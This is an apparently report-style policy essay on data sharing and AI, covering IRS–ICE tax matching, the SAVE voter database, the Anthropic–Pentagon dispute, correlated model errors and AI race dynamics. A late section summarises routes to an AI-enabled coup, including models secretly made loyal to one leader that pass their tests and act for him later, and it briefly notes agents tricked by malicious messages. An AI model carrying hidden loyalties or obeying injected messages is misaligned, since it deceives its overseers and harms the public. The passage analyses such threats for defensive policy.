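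Roughly 90% of these matches relied on a name and a tax number. The law requires anyone requesting the data to supply the taxpayer's address, but the IRS checked only that ICE's address field contained a number that could be a postal code. Some fields read "Unknown Address". The IRS later estimated that under 5% of the disclosures involved incomplete or insufficient addresses.

The law also limits disclosure to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation. One ICE employee received all 47,000 or so answers.

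In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the written agreement for the IRS to share taxpayer data with ICE was probably lawful. On 8 September it found that the procedure the agencies had actually used was probably unlawful, and it left a ban on that procedure in place. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the judges objected to automated review of millions of records with no individual checks.

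Getting the addresses back is harder than stopping new disclosures. FedScoop's *Federal judge blocks ICE from using IRS taxpayer data in enforcement* (2026) reports that a Massachusetts judge barred ICE in February from using the taxpayer data it had received. The judge also ordered the agency to give a copy of the ruling to the employee whose computer held the data. The government appealed, and the appeals court scheduled arguments for October.

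### Social Security records and voters

The government succeeded in another case. Since 1986, agencies have used a system called SAVE to check whether noncitizens qualify for benefits. In May 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected it to Social Security records and let states check many voters at once.

The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) explains how a SAVE search works. A state or local office uploads details such as a voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. SAVE passes them to the Social Security Administration, which looks for a match and sends DHS the person's full name, birth date, full number and citizenship status. The office then receives either confirmation that the person is a citizen or a request for more information. If SAVE still can't confirm citizenship, the office has to ask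 the voter for proof.

This system connects databases when they are used, since the Social Security Administration keeps its own database. But each search also gives DHS data, including the full Social Security number even if the state knew only part of it. The federal government has also built something closer to Ellison's proposal. Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* describes a separate "data lake" at the immigration service that combines Social Security numbers, biometric data, and tax, employment and medical records.

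Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the expanded SAVE verification database on 22 June 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Judge Blocks Trump Administration Expansion of SAVE Verification Database*, she found that it violated the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act, and wrote that Congress had acted decades ago to prevent this kind of "centralized data bank". In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend her ruling, partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late.

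Three weeks later the Supreme Court suspended it by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the older privacy laws are probably overridden by a 1996 immigration law, which says that nobody may restrict government bodies from sending DHS information about a person's citizenship, despite any other law. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that nothing authorised the new system. The decision lets DHS use SAVE during the appeal but doesn't settle whether it is legal.

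In one month, courts denied ICE access to addresses in tax records and allowed DHS access to Social Security records. The judges based these decisions on the wording of different laws, not on which records were more sensitive or harder to join.

SAVE also shows how errors in joined records can harm people. Texas used it to check its voters and flagged 2,724 as possible noncitizens. *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026), published by a voting-rights news site, reports that county officials have since confirmed that at least 578 of them, or 21%, were citizens. Texas has about 18 million registered voters, so wrongly flagging only one in 31,000 was enough to make a fifth of the list wrong. Naturalised citizens are especially at risk because Social Security records may still list them as noncitizens.

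Some states are eager to use the system anyway. Straight Arrow News' *A federal tool to catch unauthorized immigrants* describes a December 2025 settlement in which DHS promised Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio that it would keep the bulk searches. Texas's attorney general called SAVE "transformational" for running elections.

### Joining scientific data

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, mostly joins data about nature rather than about people. He ordered the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines the department's supercomputers with federal scientific data sets. The department is to train scientific models on that data and use AI agents to test hypotheses and run experiments in automated laboratories.

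This is pooled training, which privacy law hardly hinders. Incompatible formats, military secrets and companies' ownership of their results are more likely to cause problems, and the order calls for rules on access and security to deal with them.

The Genesis Mission is therefore a much better test than SAVE of whether joining technical knowledge could create a dangerous ability. The department could train one model on all the laboratories' results and a separate model on each laboratory's results, then compare them. If the combined model could do something hazardous that none of the others could, that would provide the laboratory evidence currently missing for the claim that the risk lies in joining data sources.

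### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US agencies can already buy location and browsing records, so the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about what an AI may do with them. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. It would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses".

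According to The Decoder, which draws on the *New York Times* and the *Atlantic*, talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down in late February 2026 over bulk commercial data on Americans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wanted permission to collect and process data such as locations and browsing histories. The *Atlantic* also listed chatbot queries, search histories and card payments, which analysts could cross-reference. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, but would not let the Pentagon use it on the commercial data.

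Anthropic argued that the law had been written without AI in mind and permitted too much. A 2022 intelligence report supports part of this. According to The Spokesman-Review, the report found that agencies regarded purchased data as publicly available and thought they could analyse it without a warrant. Anthropic also insisted that it did not want to take part in military decisions beyond its two exceptions.

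Michael replied that the Pentagon did not engage in unlawful domestic surveillance, with or without AI. According to a person cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he had also argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say over how it uses the technology. Pentagon leaders were also alarmed at how much they depended on one supplier. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, describes how they realised that Claude had become indispensable and that they could lose access to it.

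Michael's assurance doesn't address Anthropic's worry, because Anthropic feared surveillance that is legal. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), thought the Pentagon was unlikely to want Claude for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. He may be right about the Pentagon's intentions, but the law restricts purchased data much less than data the government gathers itself.

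The Pentagon has a good point about who should decide. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and another company may make a different choice. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within days. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reports that the deal, as first announced, accepted "all lawful purposes" and addressed the "unconstrained" collection of Americans' private information but did not explicitly bar the collection of public information. Congress could set one rule for everyone. Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon’s Fight With Anthropic* notes that a bill on government purchases of commercial data passed the House in 2024 but failed in the Senate.

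On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excluded Claude from the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' defence work. Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) attributes the different results to the wording of the laws. A California judge set aside one designation on 27 August because that law covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The D.C. Circuit upheld the other, made under a law that covers "any person" who might manipulate a product.

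On 25 September 2026, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation under that second law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They gave weight to Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse some tasks, and to the fact that it had refused government users more than once. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she objected to applying the law to an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

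Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

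Neither court decided whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data on Americans. But if the September ruling stands, suppliers will have a reason not to build refusals into their systems. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials made a similar point.

### China's reluctant agencies

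China's central government is less constrained by courts and elections, and it openly wants to join public data. In 2022 it published a plan for a national system of government data, and in 2023 it opened a National Data Administration. Regulations in force since August 2025 require agencies to share data with one another and forbid them from collecting data they can get from another agency.

The repeated orders suggest that agencies haven't been obeying them. The 2022 plan listed inadequate sharing and inconsistent standards as problems. Vincent Brussee's book *Social Credit* (2023) studies the system that is supposed to record whether people and companies follow the rules. Brussee found it fragmented and much less automated than the giant database scoring every citizen that foreign reporters often describe.

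An agency that shares its records loses some control over them, may have its mistakes discovered by other officials, and may get the blame for a leak, while most of the benefits go to someone else. The map company has similar reasons for keeping its traffic data from a competitor, except that agencies compete for standing and budgets instead of customers. Harari leaves out officials with these motives when he describes an autocracy that processes everything centrally.

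Data can still flow from the state to companies. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese face-recognition firms that won contracts with the police. A contract brings money and experience as well as data, so to isolate the effect of the data, they compared contracts with police who had many surveillance cameras to contracts with police who had few. Firms with the data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software.

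This is good evidence that government data can make private AI firms more productive. It is weaker evidence for the effect of joining different kinds of data, because the firms mainly gained more video of faces. A contract with one well-equipped police force was also enough for a firm to benefit, without a national database.

### Which barriers does AI weaken?

Technical difficulty did not decide any of the American disputes over personal records. Matching 1.28 million people by name and tax number is routine, and AI makes messier records easier to match by reading free text and reconciling incompatible formats.

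Bureaucratic barriers to sharing data have lasted better in China than in the United States, where Trump gave agencies 30 days to cancel guidance that restricted it. AI weakens such barriers when they depend on officials who might refuse to run a search, because, as Amodei points out, it needs very few operators. An agency can still keep its files from a very capable model by refusing to release them, unless the model breaks in.

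Legal barriers were the most effective, though not consistently. Congress ended the National Data Center and most of Total Information Awareness, and judges blocked the tax exchange. The Supreme Court's SAVE decision shows that an older, broadly worded law can permit data sharing that another law forbids.

Without any change in the law, AI can remove a practical limit that lawmakers took for granted. If an ICE officer needed ten minutes to prepare each request for a tax address, the 1.28 million requests would take about 213,000 hours, or more than 100 years of one person's working time. In practice, the rule that officials must be "personally and directly engaged" limits how many people the government can look up. A model that prepared the requests would remove that limit unless judges required a human investigator for every case, as the D.C. Circuit in effect did in September. No such rule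 protects people whose location histories an agency has bought.

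## Does keeping data and models apart reduce the risk?

If the forecast about competition is right, and hospitals, banks and AI companies keep their data and models to themselves for decades, no company or official could look up everything about everyone, and a single break-in or seizure would expose less. Rival developers could also catch each other's mistakes, but they may take fewer precautions as they try to get ahead of each other.

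### One big store or ten small ones

If a company holds records on ten million people and has a 1% chance each year of losing them all to a thief, its expected loss is 100,000 records a year. If ten companies each held a million of those records, with the same 1% chance each, the expected loss would still be 100,000. The chance of at least one theft would rise to 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), while the chance of losing everything would fall to almost nothing. Splitting the records this way therefore protects against the worst case without reducing the average loss, and small companies may have worse security than a big one.

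Splitting the data by kind reduces the risk more. A thief who steals only the phone log doesn't learn R. Okafor's treatment, so keeping the log apart from the hospital's records also reduces the harm from each theft. A government that seizes the log has to make a second demand for the treatments, which gives the hospital or a judge a chance to refuse.

The near-zero chance of losing everything depends on the ten companies failing independently. If they all run the same software, one flaw could expose all ten data stores. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes variety as insurance because institutions that differ tend to fail for unrelated reasons. Researchers have measured how far this is true of different AI models.

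### Three models that miss the same faults

A power company uses models from three rival developers to look for faults in its control software. Each model misses 10% of the faults. If their mistakes are independent, the share that all three miss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose half of each model's misses come from a shared cause, such as an error in a programming guide that all three were trained on. Then all three miss the same 5% of faults, plus only about another 0.01% through separate mistakes. Out of 1,000 faults, about 50 get through instead of one. A fourth model trained on the same guide would still miss those 50.

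Real models often resemble the second case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as independent errors would produce. The researchers convert this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

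n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With independent errors, a majority vote would have been wrong about 2% of the time, but it was wrong 6.7% of the time. On 300 comparisons about safety, the vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below the average model's 71%.

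Buying models from different companies may not help much. Errors by leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, so it can't be used directly in the power company's calculation.

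Some of the overlap may come from the tests. Some questions are hard for every model, and when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each question was for the leading models, the correlation among six of those models fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. A test's official answer can also be wrong, so that every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. Models that are right 92% of the time make few errors, so even a few such questions would noticeably increase the overlap.

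There is also evidence that rival companies' models can make different errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks, although the weaker models' errors were strongly correlated with each other (about 0.90). Combining models can help even when their errors are only partly independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it describes, combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent.

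A company that wants a second opinion should therefore measure which models make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of older, weaker ones. Adding five weak models to six leading ones raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, though GPT, Claude and Grok did better on their own, at 93.3%. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using models from different families didn't reduce shared errors, and that the most useful pairing joined a model that readily reached a verdict with one that was reluctant to. That study compared only six arrangements. An engineer, or a test that runs the control software, may be a better check than another language model.

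### One model behind many products

Having several models protects against the failure of one. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish between the risk from one widely used model and the risk that several models fail in the same way. More suppliers reduce the first risk, but the second remains if their models share a weakness.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a small number of models underpin products in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread to every product that depends on it. They add that separately developed models may also share weaknesses because they come to process information in similar ways. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), British financial regulators worry about reliance on a few suppliers partly because a bank that buys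 a model can't easily see how many other banks depend on it.

Sharing a model can do harm even when the model works as intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can rank them by its own judgement or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the second name on the list. If that firm ranks the applicants itself, its first choice is often still available, and is on average better than its second choice.

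Both firms can end up worse off, as these invented figures show. Suppose each firm's new employee is worth 10 if both firms use their own judgement. If only one uses the algorithm, it gets 11 and its rival gets 8.5, because the best applicant is more often already taken. If both use it, each gets 9. A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does (11 rather than 10, or 9 rather than 8.5), so both adopt it and end up with 9 instead of 10. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under fairly mild conditions, but only when the algorithm isn't too much better than the firms' own judgement.

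Critics of such sharing also fear that one algorithm could shut the same people out of every job. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none, though some rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

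Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who is left without a job but not how many people are. They add that one algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination than 20. They accept that varied algorithms can make better use of information, but point out that a single product could combine them all, if that proved practical.

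This is a good reply about jobs, but it doesn't apply to safety checks, because the number of undetected faults isn't fixed. When the power company's three models all miss the same fault, that number goes up.

### Rivals in a hurry

More developers may also mean fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

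If the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each settles on

s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

Cutting precautions gives a team a better chance of winning. It also makes disaster more likely, but only if that team wins, which is less likely when there are many teams. So the more rivals a team has, the less its own carelessness adds to the chance of disaster.

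The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when µ = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the danger in every row, and less enmity reduces it. Knowing more about capabilities is also more dangerous than knowing nothing, which is a problem for proposals that laboratories publish their progress. However, more teams can be safer if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

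These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that finishing first is decisive, whereas open-weight AI models currently match the leaders' hacking ability within six or seven months, which should weaken the incentive to rush. But the model also leaves out disasters caused by teams that finish second or third, and including them would raise the estimated danger from extra teams.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more, but increased that player's own risk of a setback. The researchers expected a higher maximum risk to make people more careful, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Participants chose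 the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their rival had just chosen it. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need further testing. If they hold up, telling a laboratory that its rivals are slowing down may encourage safe development more than telling it that the technology is dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, or agreeing to take more precautions than each team would choose alone. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed shared limits on new models, which would be such an agreement. Bengio and colleagues note that without an agreement, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. But fragmentation makes agreement harder because more pairs of laboratories have to trust each other. Three laboratories form three pairs, and the 17 that Korinek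 and Vipra counted form 136.

### Too few developers

Merging every team into one project would end the race, but it would give the project's leaders enormous power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They describe three routes:

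- A head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- The head of an AI project secretly makes its systems loyal to him, and they pass their tests and later act for him inside the army or government.
- A few insiders keep the best AI for hacking, planning and weapons design to themselves.

The first route extends Amodei's point that autocracies have always depended on people who might refuse.

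Using models from rival companies helps much more against the second route than against ordinary errors. Models from different companies share blind spots because they learn from similar data, but if a chief executive plants a loyalty in one company's model, there is no obvious reason for it to appear in a competitor's. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

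Their other proposals don't require many developers. A single project could still let outsiders audit its models for hidden loyalties, and could give several institutions access to its best systems so that no insider has sole access. A few developers with outside auditors and common limits might avoid both a crowded race and a single centre of power. That depends on the auditors being able to find hidden loyalties and the developers not colluding.

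### Choosing what to separate

"Keeping things apart" can mean several policies, which protect against different dangers.

| Measure | What it keeps apart | Main danger it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on reusing data | Records and new uses for them | Power over people | Legal exceptions and careless consent |
| Access tiers for biological data | Hazardous data and most users | Biological weapons | Copies that have already spread |
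| Separate permissions for each agent | An agent and other systems | AI acting against its operators | Agents that break in |
| Limits on one organisation's control | Data, models and the power to use them | Seizure of power | A more crowded race |

Limits on reuse apply even when one company owns all the data. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and generally forbids using it for incompatible ones. A company that owned both a clinic and an advertising business couldn't simply hand the patients' files to the advertisers. Such limits protect Okafor better than having many clinics that are each free to sell their records.

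Access tiers would leave most biological data open and require checks on anyone who wanted the small part most useful for making a pathogen more dangerous. This fits the evidence that one specialised data set can matter more than a hundred ordinary ones. The tiers would have to cover data that a system looks up as well as training data, since the models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a passage about a subject filtered out of their training data when someone supplied it. Data that is already public would be very hard to restrict, so tiers are most useful for unpublished results.

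Separate permissions limit the damage from one mistake. If the agent that books Okafor's appointments can't open patients' files, a malicious message that tricks the agent won't expose those files. But after the Hugging Face break-in, treating permissions as a complete defence against agents that are good at hacking would be reckless.

Rules can limit how widely one organisation's system is used, as well as what the organisation owns. Some critics, to whom Hedden and Raghavan respond, have proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending. Such a law would force employers to use several suppliers, but it might add little variety if those suppliers' models made the same mistakes.

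### When competition policy spreads data

Privacy and competition policy conflict when a regulator makes a dominant company share its data, as the European Commission has done with Google's search records. Sharing reduces concentration but creates more copies. Suppose Google and ten recipients each have a 1% chance of a leak in a year. The chance of at least one leak is 10.5%, compared with 1% if Google alone held the data. Each recipient holds a full copy, unlike the ten companies that split ten million records between them, so the expected number of leaked records is 11 times as high.

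Removing identifying details makes each leak less harmful but the data less useful to competitors. Rare queries are the most likely to identify someone, and they are also the queries small search engines have the fewest examples of. Google's rivals gain little from the order if the Commission protects users too strictly, but ten more companies may receive users' private information if the protections are too weak.

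Privacy rules can also strengthen a dominant company. A rule that only stops companies from sharing data with each other leaves Google free to combine data from its own products, while a newcomer with one product has nothing to combine. Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act avoids this by restricting how the largest companies combine data internally, so it serves both privacy and competition.

The Commission's limits on what recipients may do with Google's records protect users only if auditors can enforce them. A regulator can expel a company that breaks the rules, but it can't be sure that an employee hasn't kept a copy of the records.
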